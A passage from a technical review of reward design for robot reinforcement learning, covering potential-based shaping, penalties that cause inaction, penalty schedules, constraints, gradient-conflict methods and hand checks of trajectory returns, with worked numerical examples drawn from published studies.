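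The potential must also not depend on the action, because shaping would then lower the values of different actions in the same state by different amounts. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes the correction, which is for the agent to add each action's potential back to its learned value before choosing. A potential may, however, use the highest stage reached, because *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves the guarantee for potentials that depend on all the states visited so far. The policy then needs that stage as an input, as with any stored stage.

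A potential can change during training, for example because the program estimates it from growing experience. Bahrpeyma gives the form that keeps the guarantee:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Here k counts the versions of the potential. The program has to subtract the value it used when the robot arrived in s, even if it has since revised its estimate for that state. Otherwise the terms do not cancel. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* prove a similar result for episodes of fixed length with a separate potential for each time step.

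Some attempts to extend the method further have failed. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that one way of converting shaping rewards into potentials can change the best policy.

### Rewards that leave out the discount factor

Some designers pay the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the learner discounts its rewards. The plain difference can be split into two parts:

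Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping. The rest is an ordinary reward at every step, equal to 1% of the new potential when γ = 0.99. If the potential is positive, this extra reward encourages the robot to stay in high-potential states, a fault that Tan and colleagues corrected in *Robo-Dopamine*. If the potential is negative, the extra reward acts as a time penalty.

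In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot in simulation to lift a model of a person from a bed and place it in a wheelchair. At first they rewarded precise placement at every time step, so the robot rushed to the goal to collect the reward for longer and placed the model less precisely. They fixed this by rewarding only the plain difference in precision score between one step and the next. Without discounting, these differences add up to the final score minus the starting score, however long the robot takes.

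The easier transfer task has episodes of 10 seconds at 30 steps per second. Suppose a hasty robot reaches a precision score of 0.70 at step 100, a careful one reaches 0.95 at step 200, and both keep their scores until the episode ends.

| Reward for precision | Hasty robot | Careful robot |
|---|---|---|
| Score at every step, no discounting | 140 | 95 |
| Change in score, no discounting | 0.70 | 0.95 |
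| Score at every step, γ = 0.99 | 22.2 | 8.1 |
| Change in score, γ = 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

Miller and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99, so in this example the precision term alone would still favour the hasty robot. But that robot's lead falls from about 14 to 0.13, which other terms can easily outweigh, such as a bonus for bringing every tracked point on the object to its goal. The change therefore removed most of the incentive to rush. In their experiments, they added the paper's main guidance methods one at a time but did not test this change separately.

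Proper potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero would not have solved the problem, because it would have given the robot no incentive to be precise. Precision is part of what the researchers wanted, so it belongs in the task reward. One option is to reward it once, at the end. Another, for episodes of fixed length, is to keep the factor γ and leave the final potential in the return. This rewards final precision regardless of when the robot arrives, but discounting over 300 steps reduces the reward to about 5% of its original size, so the term needs a larger weight.

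After placing the object, the robot has to return to its default posture, and it still receives a reward for this at every step. This reward also favours arriving early. The researchers multiply it by a gate that closes as the object moves away from its goal, because otherwise the robot could push the object aside as it retreats and still collect the reward.

In the stacking task of Nouri and colleagues, the arm places one cube on another. The reward at each step is

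q × [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − 0.01 + 10 on success

with

Φ = −(horizontal distance + height error) / 5 cm

The height error is measured from a target that stays 5 cm above the cube's final height until the cubes are within 2.5 cm of each other horizontally. The target then comes down as the horizontal offset shrinks to 0.5 cm. The potential therefore guides the arm to bring the cube over the other one before lowering it, which makes the arm less likely to knock the lower cube away.

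This potential is never positive, so leaving out γ adds a penalty that shrinks as the cube nears its target. When the horizontal distance and height error add up to 10 cm, the potential is −2 and the extra penalty is 0.02 per step, twice the fixed step cost. Over 200 steps at that distance, the discounted extra penalty would total only about 1.7, compared with a success bonus of 10. The extra term is never positive, so it can't reward hovering, but it could make an early failure slightly more attractive if failures ended the episode.

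The factor q is 1 until the arm begins to release the cube and 0 afterwards, which turns off the shaping term. Release starts automatically once the cube is within 1 cm of its target position horizontally and 1.5 cm vertically, and a fixed routine then opens the gripper and moves it upwards. If the cube slides away during this retreat, the arm loses no shaping reward, but it still misses the success bonus, which matters far more.

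Switching the term off also leaves the potential at the moment of release in the return, just like a non-zero potential at the end of an episode. The formula keeps this potential between −0.75 and 0, so it acts as a small penalty for releasing the cube off-centre, which fits the task's goal. The policy receives a release flag as an input, so it can tell whether the shaping term is on. Nouri and colleagues report stacking results only for this version of the reward, so we can't tell whether the missing γ had any effect.

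A reward term labelled "potential-based" may still use the wrong formula. In *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Narendra, Maribjonov and colleagues (2026) apply the label to a plain difference in potential multiplied by an adjustable weight, again with rewards discounted at 0.99. Their general formula does not fix the sign of the potential, so the extra term could reward lingering in one task and penalise it in another.

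### What the guarantee does not cover

Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged may still not help the robot find it, or find it sooner. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose value estimates start at the potential. Bahrpeyma adds that this applies to learners that store values in a table, and that the two behave identically only under certain rules for choosing actions. The equivalence does not carry over directly to neural networks, but it shows that shaping acts as an initial guess about the value of each state.

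The ideal guess would be the true value of each state under the best policy. Every state would then have a shaped value of zero under that policy, which Klassen notes would make learning easy. A designer who knew those values would already have solved the task, but a rough estimate of the remaining effort can still help. In another of Ng and colleagues' examples, an agent crosses a grid where each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. They estimated the number of steps left as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

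A poor guess can lead the robot into a dead end. In another task in *Into My Arms*, the humanoid has to put a large ball into a raised box. With a reward based on the direct distance to the goal, the robot carried the ball against the side of the box and did not learn to go over it. This reward was not potential-based, but a potential built from the same distance would point the robot in the same direction. Giving the ball a path up and over the side solved the problem. A designer could base a potential on the remaining length of such a path.

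The final penalty can also mislead a robot early in training. In the reach-grasp-place example, letting go at the goal subtracts 3 from the reward at once, while holding on subtracts only about 0.03 per step. Apart from the task reward, the two choices are equal once the learner's value estimates include the penalty at the end of the episode. Until then, letting go may look worse, even though the formula does not change how policies rank.

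*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary shaping with potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot. The potential-based version learned only marginally faster, but it was much less sensitive to the scale of the terms. Since the guarantee also holds for any weight on the potential, potential-based shaping is a sensible choice when there is little time for tuning.

Potential-based shaping also preserves the faults in the rest of the reward. If Miller and colleagues had kept rewarding precision at every step, racing would have remained the best behaviour under any potential. Likewise, if a composite reward has an unsafe stage term, adding a safe shaping term does not change how the other terms rank policies.

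### When unsafe shaping may be worth using

Setting the final potential to zero can make failed episodes less informative. If the task reward is zero everywhere except at the goal, every episode that misses the goal has the same return from a given starting state, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out. An arm that almost places the block scores no better overall than one that never touches it, although individual steps still give guidance. The paper therefore leaves the final potentials in place, which may speed up learning but gives up the guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same.

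Guidance that may change which behaviour is best can still be reasonable if the robot learns nothing with the safer kind. Much of the guidance in *Into My Arms* is of this kind, because the robot earns reward at every step for keeping its body close to the person and for following a suggested path. Without these methods, the robot often threw or flipped the model of the person, and in the harder transfer task only one of five training runs succeeded. With them, it carried the person in a similar way in every run. The reward was not the only difference, because the policy trained without these methods also received less information about the positions of the robot's body and the object.

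The researchers report that the guidance terms contributed only about 5% to 10% of the return. In the easier transfer task, the robot completed the suggested path after about 5 million training steps and later departed from it. This is good evidence that the guidance did not dictate the final movement, but it does not prove that the best policy was unchanged, since even a small term can determine which of two behaviours is best when their task rewards are almost equal.

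Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that unsafe shaping is common in driving research. They warn that a faster start can hide lower final performance, and they recommend defining the task reward separately from the shaping terms and reporting the return for both. The designer can then see whether training is raising the shaped return while the task return stays flat or falls.

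Another option is to use unsafe shaping only temporarily. Knox and colleagues describe a training schedule for driving in which the collision penalty starts small and grows to its proper size as the car improves. The small initial penalty keeps an unskilled car from learning to stay parked. Behboudian and colleagues' method also reduces its shaping rewards to zero during training. Once shaping ends, the best policy is again the one that earns the most task reward, though a robot that has learned a poor habit may still need to explore more to find it.

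If the learner reuses stored experience, changing the reward creates another problem, because the stored rewards come from the old formula. Nouri and colleagues faced this when they raised the lifting policy's target height from 3 to 5 and then 10 cm, and they cleared its stored experience each time. A designer who fades out a shaping term gradually can keep the data by storing each term separately and recomputing the total with the current weights.

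## Penalties and unequal term sizes that stop the task being learned

Penalties may also need to be introduced gradually during training. A penalty for effort, falling or collisions applies from the first step, but the robot earns the task reward only after it has learned the task. Until then, it may get its highest return by doing nothing, even if completing the task would earn far more than the penalties subtract.

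### Why a beginner may do best by standing still

Suppose an arm holds an object and has 100 steps to carry it to a shelf. Success earns 10, dropping the object costs 5, and each step of movement costs 0.02. An attempt takes all 100 steps, so it costs 2 in effort. If the arm succeeds with probability p, its expected return without discounting is

10p − 5(1 − p) − 2 = 15p − 7

An arm that never moves gets 0. An arm that tries the task averages −6.25 at a success rate of 5% and 7.25 at 95%. As with hovering, the better choice depends on how often the arm succeeds, and trying scores higher than staying still only when the success rate is above about 47%.

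Penalties also affect learning sooner than the task reward does. Every random movement incurs an effort penalty, so training favors smaller movements from the first episode. The first success may come thousands of episodes later, and by then the arm may hardly be moving.

Removing the drop penalty lowers the success rate above which trying is worthwhile from 47% to 20%. Removing the effort penalty as well makes trying worthwhile at any chance of success. With both penalties in place, the success reward would have to exceed 135 to make trying worthwhile at a success rate of 5%.

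*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) reports this fault in a simulated two-legged robot that walks over obstacles. Its reward has terms for forward progress and keeping the head steady, and penalties for falling and effort. A random policy falls far more often than it walks forward, and early in training the agent stood still. The researchers traced this to the falling penalty by measuring how much each term influenced the agent's actions.

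They then started the falling penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1. Over 10 trials, the agent made significantly more forward progress in the first 200,000 training updates than with a constant weight. The constant weight also produced good policies eventually, so in this case the penalty only delayed learning.

The schedule's units are worth checking before copying it. After a short warm-up, the printed formula is tanh(0.0004 × (t − 100)), where t is the number of updates. As printed, it gives a weight of 0.96 after about 5,100 updates, but according to the text the weight came close to 1 after a million.

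Collision penalties can do similar harm. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) trained a mobile robot to drive to a goal among obstacles. They found that penalising collisions mainly hindered exploration and did not improve the final policies, so they left the penalty out. A collision still ended the episode, so the robot lost its chance to earn the reward of 100 for reaching the goal.

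A penalty that is too low can also lead an agent to stand still. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) describes a competition to control a simulated walker in which one team's agents settled for standing still because the penalty for moving at the wrong speed was very low. The team multiplied the penalty by 8 and capped it at 12. Walking at the correct speed still earned 10 per step, but standing still now earned slightly less than zero.

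### Adding the penalties after the robot has learned the task

Freitag and colleagues' 2024 paper generalizes the delayed penalty into a two-phase method. The robot first learns from the terms that help it do the task, then from the full reward, which includes penalties and other terms for style. The program switches to the second phase once the policy has reliably chosen actions to which the value function assigns high values. It stores both rewards for every step so that old experience remains usable after the switch.

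Tests of the method covered 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simple simulated bodies, with an added penalty for large actions. The table gives average episode rewards for four of these tasks. The rewards include the penalty at full weight, and each average covers four random seeds. TD3 and SAC are standard learning algorithms.

| Task | TD3, full reward throughout | TD3, two phases | SAC, full reward throughout | SAC, two phases |
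|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger spin | −80 | 561 | −118 | 630 |
| Walker run | −61 | 202 | −103 | 196 |
| Ball in cup | 867 | 439 | 407 | 853 |
| Finger turn (easy) | −732 | −579 | 293 | 11 |

The −80 score for finger spin matches that of a policy that has learned to do nothing. During training, TD3 adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each action, and over an episode of 1,000 steps, that noise alone would incur a penalty of about 80.

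In the ball-in-cup task, the two phases appear to lower the average score with TD3 and raise it with SAC. But each average covers only four seeds, and the standard deviation of the lower score is above 750 in both cases, so one or two failed runs could account for either difference.

Freitag and colleagues report that some policies that succeeded in the first phase got worse in the second. The full penalties may have returned too early. In the carrying example, the full reward favours attempting the task only once the arm succeeds in more than 47% of attempts. If the full penalties return when it succeeds in only 40%, standing still is again the better choice. The switch between phases also depended on a hand-set threshold, which some runs never reached because they had not learned the task.

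A later version addresses both problems. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, start the second phase when the task reward stops improving, and then phase in the other terms gradually. The reward is

(1 − w) × task terms + w × behaviour terms

where w rises from 0 to a target value. On four simulated arm tasks, such as picking up a cube or pulling one with a tool, they added terms against jerk, effort and abrupt actions. With a target weight of 0.25, the success rate rose from 62.1% with the full reward throughout to 97.6% with two phases. On the mobile robot, it rose from 52.4% to 65.8%, averaged over three target weights.

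These results come from three seeds per setting, but the gain on the arm tasks is large. At higher target weights, success rates fell even with two phases, so the method widens the range of usable weights, but the choice of weight still matters. The total reward was sometimes lower with two phases, mostly in tasks where the task reward stayed low and an agent could earn reward from the behaviour terms instead.

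The two papers disagree about how much reusing stored experience matters. In the first, clearing it at the switch made little difference on three tasks, while resetting the policy and value networks did serious harm. The second calls reusing it critical for stable training. The first paper also cites a study of autonomous trucks in which a three-stage reward curriculum was largely ineffective.

### Ending the episode to escape penalties

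A time penalty may get a motionless robot moving, but it can also give a quick failure a higher return than a slow success, as in the earlier example of an object knocked off the table. Suppose the arm in the carrying example also loses 0.1 per step until the episode ends, and dropping the object ends it. Standing still now has a return of −10, while deliberately dropping the object within 5 steps has a return of −5.6, including the penalties for time and effort, so dropping is the better of the two. A real attempt has an expected return of 15p − 17, which beats dropping only if the arm succeeds more than 76% of the time, a higher threshold than without the time penalty.

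Increasing the drop penalty to 9.5 would make dropping worse than standing still, but it would also make real attempts riskier. The arm would then need a success rate of 59%, up from the original 47%. If the time penalty continues after a drop, the threshold returns to 47%, because every choice then incurs the same total time penalty.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows how a controller can avoid costs by ending an episode early, using the simple task of keeping a pendulum upright. The researchers plotted the total cost for a range of controller settings. When they ended episodes as soon as the pendulum tilted more than 2 radians, a false optimum appeared at settings that tipped it past that limit.

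A penalty for ending the episode, or a bonus for every step before the end, reduced the problem, but the designer has to tune the size of the penalty or bonus. If no reward can be negative, ending the episode can never raise the return. The paper suggests non-negative rewards as a default, although they slowed the search for good pendulum movements compared with costs.

When rewards are never negative, ending an episode early can act as a penalty. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to copy example movements, ended the episode when a character's torso or head hit the ground. The character earned nothing for the rest of the episode, which discouraged falling. Ending early also kept the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the ground.

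The sign of a reward term is easy to get wrong. Freitag and colleagues' 2024 paper scales the style terms for the mobile robot to between −1 and 1, rather than between 0 and 1, "to discourage the robot from learning to immediately crash". But a range of 0 to 1 would discourage crashing more, because each further step could only add reward. Freitag and colleagues may have meant to reject a range of −1 to 0.

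Penalties can also make a robot wait. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a walking robot receives its task reward for being at a target location at the end of the episode, but penalties for joint acceleration, torque and collisions apply throughout. Walking incurs larger penalties than standing, and later penalties are discounted, so the robot gains by setting off as late as possible.

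### Constraints that shrink the penalties

A constraint sets a limit, such as a maximum joint torque, instead of penalizing every unit of torque. *CaT* (2024), short for "constraints as terminations", enforces limits by cutting off the robot's future reward with some probability, δ, while the simulation continues. δ is zero while the robot respects every limit and grows with the size of the worst violation. Because not every violation cuts off the reward, the robot can learn how to recover, which it could not do under the simpler rule of always cutting it off.

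Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, applied CaT to a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. The robot has to walk over lunar terrain and bring its gripper to a given position and angle. CaT multiplies the whole reward at each step by 1 − δ, and they point out that this has the side effect of shrinking any penalties along with the task reward.

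Suppose the robot earns 0.5 for the task at some step and loses 0.8 for using power, a total of −0.3. If it breaks a limit and δ is 0.25, the total becomes −0.225, so it gains by breaking the limit. Later rewards also count for less, which helps the robot if they are negative too. Forceful movements tend both to break limits and to use a lot of power, so the penalty for breaking limits weakens during the movements it is most needed to discourage.

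Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore replaced each penalty with a reward for the opposite behaviour. For power, the reward is exp(−power / μ), where μ is a constant. This reward equals 1 when the robot uses no power and falls towards 0 as power rises. Every other term is also non-negative, so breaking a limit can only lower the return.

With this change, zero is the lowest possible reward, so the robot can no longer avoid a negative reward by violating a constraint. The power term is still weakened during a violation, and if δ is 1, the robot earns nothing whether it uses a little power or a lot. A robot that stands still also collects the full rewards for low power and smooth actions. The task reward has to outweigh them, or the robot may again learn to do nothing.

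Their robot learned the task, with average errors of 3.22 cm and 6.83 degrees over 5,000 simulated episodes on easy terrain. They did not train a version with ordinary penalties, so the case for non-negative terms rests on the formula. They did test the robot without the softer constraints, which cap δ at 25%. It still tracked its targets about as well but exceeded the knee torque limit 13.92% of the time instead of 0.006%.

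### Large terms that drown out small ones

Stage terms can also delay learning if their sizes differ too much. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* reports a test in which a robot's gripper has to track four points in order. In one version of the reward, completed stages kept giving their maximum reward. The robot was stuck at the third stage for about 3,000 training iterations because the large rewards from earlier stages made the small initial rewards for the fourth hard for the learner to detect.

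The robots' learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), helps explain this. PPO updates a policy according to how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) notes that standard versions of PPO rescale these differences to a standard deviation of 1. If the earlier terms vary by about 10 and the new term by 0.5, rescaling shrinks the new term's variation to about 0.05, which random variation in the larger terms can easily hide.

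The researchers also tried cutting the rewards for completed stages to their minimum, but this failed, as keeping them had. The robot never got past the first stage, because moving on meant losing a reward it had already learned to collect.

Their own method changes the weights from one episode to the next. If the last episode ended in a term's stage, the first rule applies, and otherwise the second:

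new weight = min(K × old weight, maximum)

new weight = max(old weight / K, minimum)

K is a number slightly above 1 that sets how fast the weights change. If K were 1.1, for example, a term that starts at 1 would reach 2.6 after ten episodes in its stage, while a term for another stage would fall from 20 to 7.7. The robot therefore gets stronger rewards for the stage where it is stuck. If it forgets an earlier stage and starts failing there, the weights for that stage rise again.

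In the full pick-and-place task, a single robot trained this way succeeded in 93.6% of 500 simulated trials. The version that kept rewarding completed stages never succeeded, because it stalled after bringing the object to the goal. The method still needs a reliable test of the current stage and a hand-set maximum for each term, ranging from 0.2 to 100. Once the robot has completed the last stage in five consecutive episodes, the weights stay fixed, so the reward is stable for the rest of training.

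### Terms that push the policy in opposite directions

Improving one reward term can worsen another, even when the two are similar in size. Each term has a gradient, the direction of change in the policy's parameters that increases that term's return fastest. Two terms are in gradient conflict if their gradients have a negative inner product, meaning the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. A small step along one gradient then lowers the other term's return.

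Suppose a policy has two parameters, the task gradient is (1, 0), and the effort penalty's gradient is (−2, 1). The two gradients conflict because their inner product is −2. A step along their sum, (−1, 1), reduces the penalty but makes the robot worse at the task. Early in training, many such steps can lead to inaction.

Munn and colleagues' method, GCR-PPO, removes the part of the penalty gradient that opposes the task. It works in four steps:

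1. A value network with a separate output for each reward term estimates what the robot can expect from that term.
2. The program uses these estimates to compute a separate gradient for each term, and rescales all the terms by one common factor so that their relative sizes stay the same.
3. If a penalty gradient p conflicts with a task gradient t, the program replaces p with p − (p · t / |t|²) t, which is at right angles to t. If two task terms or two penalty terms conflict, it adjusts both.
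4. The program adds up the adjusted gradients and updates the policy.

In the example, the penalty gradient becomes (0, 1) and the sum becomes (1, 1), so the task improves. But the effort penalty gets slightly worse, and for a very small step the total return doesn't change, whereas the original sum would have raised it. GCR-PPO therefore gives up some immediate return to protect progress on the task.

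Munn and colleagues compared GCR-PPO with ordinary PPO on 13 simulated tasks from IsaacLab, a widely used robot-learning toolkit, with 10 seeds each. The table shows seven of these tasks. The change is the difference between the two methods' final rewards divided by the average of those rewards.

| Task | Average number of conflicting pairs of terms | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Franka arm reaches a target | 0.20 | −0.8% |
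| Shadow hand turns a cube | 0.39 | −2.4% |
| Franka arm lifts a cube | 0.91 | +1.0% |
| Franka arm opens a drawer | 2.32 | +0.3% |
| Humanoid moves forward | 3.13 | +19.2% |
| Allegro hand turns a cube | 4.55 | +4.1% |
| Digit humanoid walks and moves its arms | 30.71 | +34.2% |

The average gain over the 13 tasks is 4.6%, but most of that comes from two tasks. The other 11 average about 0.6%, and the median gain over all 13 is 1.0%. The paper's headline figure of 9.5% also includes two sets of tasks that the researchers built by adding style objectives to humanoid running and throwing, where the gains were 79.7% and 2.6%.

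Tasks with more conflict generally gained more from GCR-PPO, with a rank correlation of 0.736. This supports the idea that the gains come from fixing conflict. However, the measure counts conflicting pairs of terms, so it tends to grow with the number of terms, and some of the correlation may reflect overall task complexity. Within each of the two custom sets, the researchers found no significant correlation between conflict and gain.

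Prioritizing task terms helped only on the custom tasks. On the 13 standard tasks, a version that treated all terms equally gained 4.8%, slightly more than the full method. On the custom tasks, that version lost an average of 17%, while the full method gained 41%. The standard rewards were already well tuned for PPO, which may explain why priorities didn't help there. GCR-PPO lengthened training by up to 54%.

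### Weights that depend on the robot's state

In some tasks, the right balance between two terms changes from moment to moment. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation*, trained a two-wheeled robot that has to stay upright while driving around obstacles to a goal. It balances and steers with the same two wheels. The reward is

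β × balance + (1 − β) × navigation + safety

The safety term penalises high speed and, in risky states, acceleration. In the researchers' own method, β rises with the robot's tilt, from 0 when the robot is upright to 1 at 90 degrees. The table gives success rates for this method and some of the alternatives they tried.

| Method | Fixed map | Hardest random maps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | 0% | 0% |
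| β starts at 1 and falls in stages during training | 0% | 0% |
| The same schedule, without the safety term | 50% | 25% |
| GCR-PPO | 0% | 0% |
| Learned β with a limit that depends on tilt | 57% | 74% |
| β set by tilt | 98% | 95% |

The second and third rows show another case of penalties causing inaction. With the safety term, the robot ran out of time in every test. Without it, the robot reached the goal in up to half of the tests but tilted much further on the way.

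Huang and colleagues attribute their method's success to the changing conflict between the two objectives. At three points in one training run, they found that the gradients conflicted more often when the robot was nearly upright, where their formula gives navigation most of the weight.

The reward formula suggests another reason. The balance term gives 1 per step to a robot that stands upright and still. If β is fixed at 0.5, the robot can collect 0.5 per step until time runs out, while reaching the goal ends the episode and stops this reward. If β is set by tilt, the balance term gives nothing for standing upright, which removes this reason to hover.

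GCR-PPO's failure here does not contradict Munn and colleagues' results. The method prioritizes task terms over penalties, but balance and navigation are both essential. If both count as task terms, neither takes precedence, and the robot is still rewarded for standing in place after GCR-PPO removes the conflict between their gradients.

### Choosing between fixed weights, schedules, constraints and priorities

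Fixed weights are a good first choice because the reward stays the same throughout training, so the designer can compare returns from any two points. They are enough if the policy can reach, early in training, the success rate at which attempting the task earns more reward on average than not attempting it. The designer can estimate that rate from the sizes of the reward terms, and reduce the failure penalty if the rate is too high.

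A schedule makes more sense when the full reward suits a skilled robot but discourages one that is just starting to learn. The robot still finishes training on the reward the designer wanted. Schedules also have the best evidence on arm tasks of any alternative to fixed weights, because of the large gains in Freitag and colleagues' 2026 paper. They don't help if the robot can't learn the task even without penalties, as some of the 2024 tests showed.

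Constraints suit limits with a clear physical value, such as a motor's torque rating, better than general preferences such as using less energy, which have no natural cut-off. The designer also has to check that the limits leave the task possible. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues gave their robot 10 seconds per episode to reach targets up to 2.5 metres away, with a speed limit of 0.25 metres per second, so it could reach the furthest ones only by moving at the limit the whole time. It broke the limit 11.58% of the time.

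Prioritizing some gradients over others is worth trying when a reward has many conflicting terms and tuning each weight would take too long. For the arm tasks in IsaacLab, the gains were too small to justify the extra training time. This method is also risky for penalties that protect people or hardware, because the task takes priority over them whenever they conflict.

Some of these methods work well together. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues combined soft constraints with a schedule, raising the maximum δ from 5% to 25% over the first 60% of training so that the limits would not make the robot too cautious early on.

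## Testing a composite reward before training

In most of the faults described so far, an unwanted behaviour has a higher return than the one the designer wants. A designer can catch many of these faults just by listing possible behaviours and calculating their returns, before spending days on a training run.

### Ranking trajectories by hand

The test compares the returns of a few trajectories, the step-by-step records of single episodes, whose ranking from best to worst is obvious. For example, an arm might have 100 steps to reach an object, grasp it and place it at a goal. Its reward is 0.1 per step while its hand is near the object, 0.3 per step instead while it holds the object, and 1 for success, which ends the episode.

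The designer first separates the task reward from the two terms that guide the arm. The task reward is the 1 given for success, and it is the only term that measures the outcome. If it ranks two trajectories wrongly on its own, the success test needs fixing. If the ranking goes wrong only after the designer adds the guidance terms, those terms cause the error.

The next step is to write down the trajectories, all from the same starting state, and add up the rewards for each. The table lists seven from best to worst, with their undiscounted totals. The object is fragile, so knocking it into the goal counts as a failure and dropping it off the table is the worst result. The three trajectories marked with an asterisk have no obvious order among themselves.

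| Trajectory | First version | Success paid at every step | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach at step 10, grasp at 20, place at 50 | 11 | 60 | 60 |
| The same, but place at 80 | 20 | 39 | 39 |
| Reach at 10, grasp at 20, hold to the end | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Reach at 10, stay beside the object* | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Reach at 10, knock the object into the goal at 20* | 2 | 81 | 1 |
| Never move* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
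| Reach at 10, grasp at 20, drop the object off the table at 50 | 10 | 10 | −5 |

In the first version, holding the object to the end earns 25, with 1 for ten steps near the object and 24 for 80 steps of holding. Placing it at step 50 earns only 1 + 9 + 1 = 11, because success ends the holding reward. Waiting until step 80 to place it earns 9 more. The task reward alone gives 1 for either placement and 0 for holding, so the holding term causes the problem. A success bonus above 16 would make placing at step 50 clearly better than holding to the end, but placing at step 80 would still earn 9 more than placing at step 50.

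The second version gives a reward of 1 for every step the object spends at the goal and lets the episode continue. Placing the object early now scores 60 and holding it scores 25, which is the right order. But knocking the object into the goal at step 20 scores 81. The task reward alone is already higher for the knock (80) than for early placement (50), so the success test needs fixing. In both versions, dropping the object off the table also scores 10, while leaving it alone scores 0.

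The repaired version counts success only if the hand was holding the object when it entered the goal, and subtracts 15 for dropping it off the table. These changes put all the returns in the right order. Because success now depends on how the object entered the goal, the policy needs that information as an input.

The designer should repeat the sums with the discount factor used in training. At γ = 0.99, the repaired order still holds. At γ = 0.95, the drop earns about 1.0, which is more than never moving earns, because the holding rewards come before the penalty and are discounted less. Doubling the penalty to 30 corrects this.

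### Eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to driving. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a problem, while failing any of the others is a warning. The table shows the checks adapted to reaching, grasping and placing.

| Check | Question for the designer |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does any term reward a method, such as staying near the object, without a form known to be safe? |
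| 2. Order of preference | Does a bad trajectory earn more than a good one? |
| 3. Risk tolerance | How many drops per delivery would the reward accept before it favoured leaving the object alone? |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Does a trained arm repeat an unwanted behaviour that raises its return? |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Does the reward ignore something that matters, such as whether a cup stays upright? |
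| 6. Redundant terms | Do two terms measure the same thing, such as the object's height and its distance from a goal on a shelf? |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Did the reward change because it measured the task badly, or only because one algorithm failed to learn from it? |
| 8. Incomplete description | Are the discount factor, step length, time limit and every event that ends an episode written down? |

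The near-object and holding terms in the example fail the first check because neither is potential-based. A designer may still keep them, but then the second and third checks matter more.

The fourth check normally needs a trained policy, but it also works on a recording of a scripted or remote-controlled attempt. The designer takes a recording with an unwanted detour, such as putting the object down and picking it up again, and edits out the detour while changing as little else as possible. If the edited version earns less reward, the reward function probably encourages the detour.

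Redundant terms can be hard to spot because they often overlap only partly. In Knox and colleagues' example, a collision penalty and a charge for repairs both count damage to the car, but the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair charge also covers wear. They suggest moving the shared part into a separate term. The seventh check guards against a reward that suits only the algorithm used to tune it. Knox and colleagues consider tuning acceptable for a separately defined shaping term, or when watching the robot has changed the designer's view of what the task requires.

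The last check matters because the rule for ending the episode helped determine whether placing or holding earned more in the worked example. Step length also matters, because halving it would double the holding reward in the first version to about 48 and leave the success reward at 1.

### What the checks found in driving research

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They were confident that 13 used shaping and thought another two arguably did. Examples include rewards for staying in the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes, which could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian.

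They studied ten of the papers more closely, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them. Only one had fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and rules for ending an episode. For eight papers, the researchers explained how they had designed the reward, and all eight had used trial and error.

For nine of the ten rewards, Knox and colleagues could estimate the return of a car that crashes halfway to its destination and of one that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return. One of these seven, used with the driving simulator CARLA, adds 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h gained, and subtracts 2 for leaving the lane completely and 0.00002 for total damage. On a 1 km route, the crash scores 500 + 3 − 2 = 501, staying parked scores 0, and a completed trip scores 1,003.

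These estimates use assumed speeds and routes and no discounting, but most of the gaps are so wide that different assumptions would hardly matter. One of the seven rewards was for a racing game. The papers date from 2017 to 2020, so the counts do not describe current practice.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) suggests that some of the problems persisted. It lists nine papers whose rewards leave out passenger comfort and so fail the fifth check. It also describes how a car whose only route is blocked may hit the obstacle to escape the penalties for waiting. The equivalent test for an arm with a time penalty is an episode in which the object is out of reach.

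### How much risk the reward accepts

A reward can rank success above inaction and inaction above failure, yet still accept far too many failures. Knox and colleagues test this with an indifference point, the success rate p at which trying and not trying have the same expected return:

return for not trying = p × return for success + (1 − p) × return for failure

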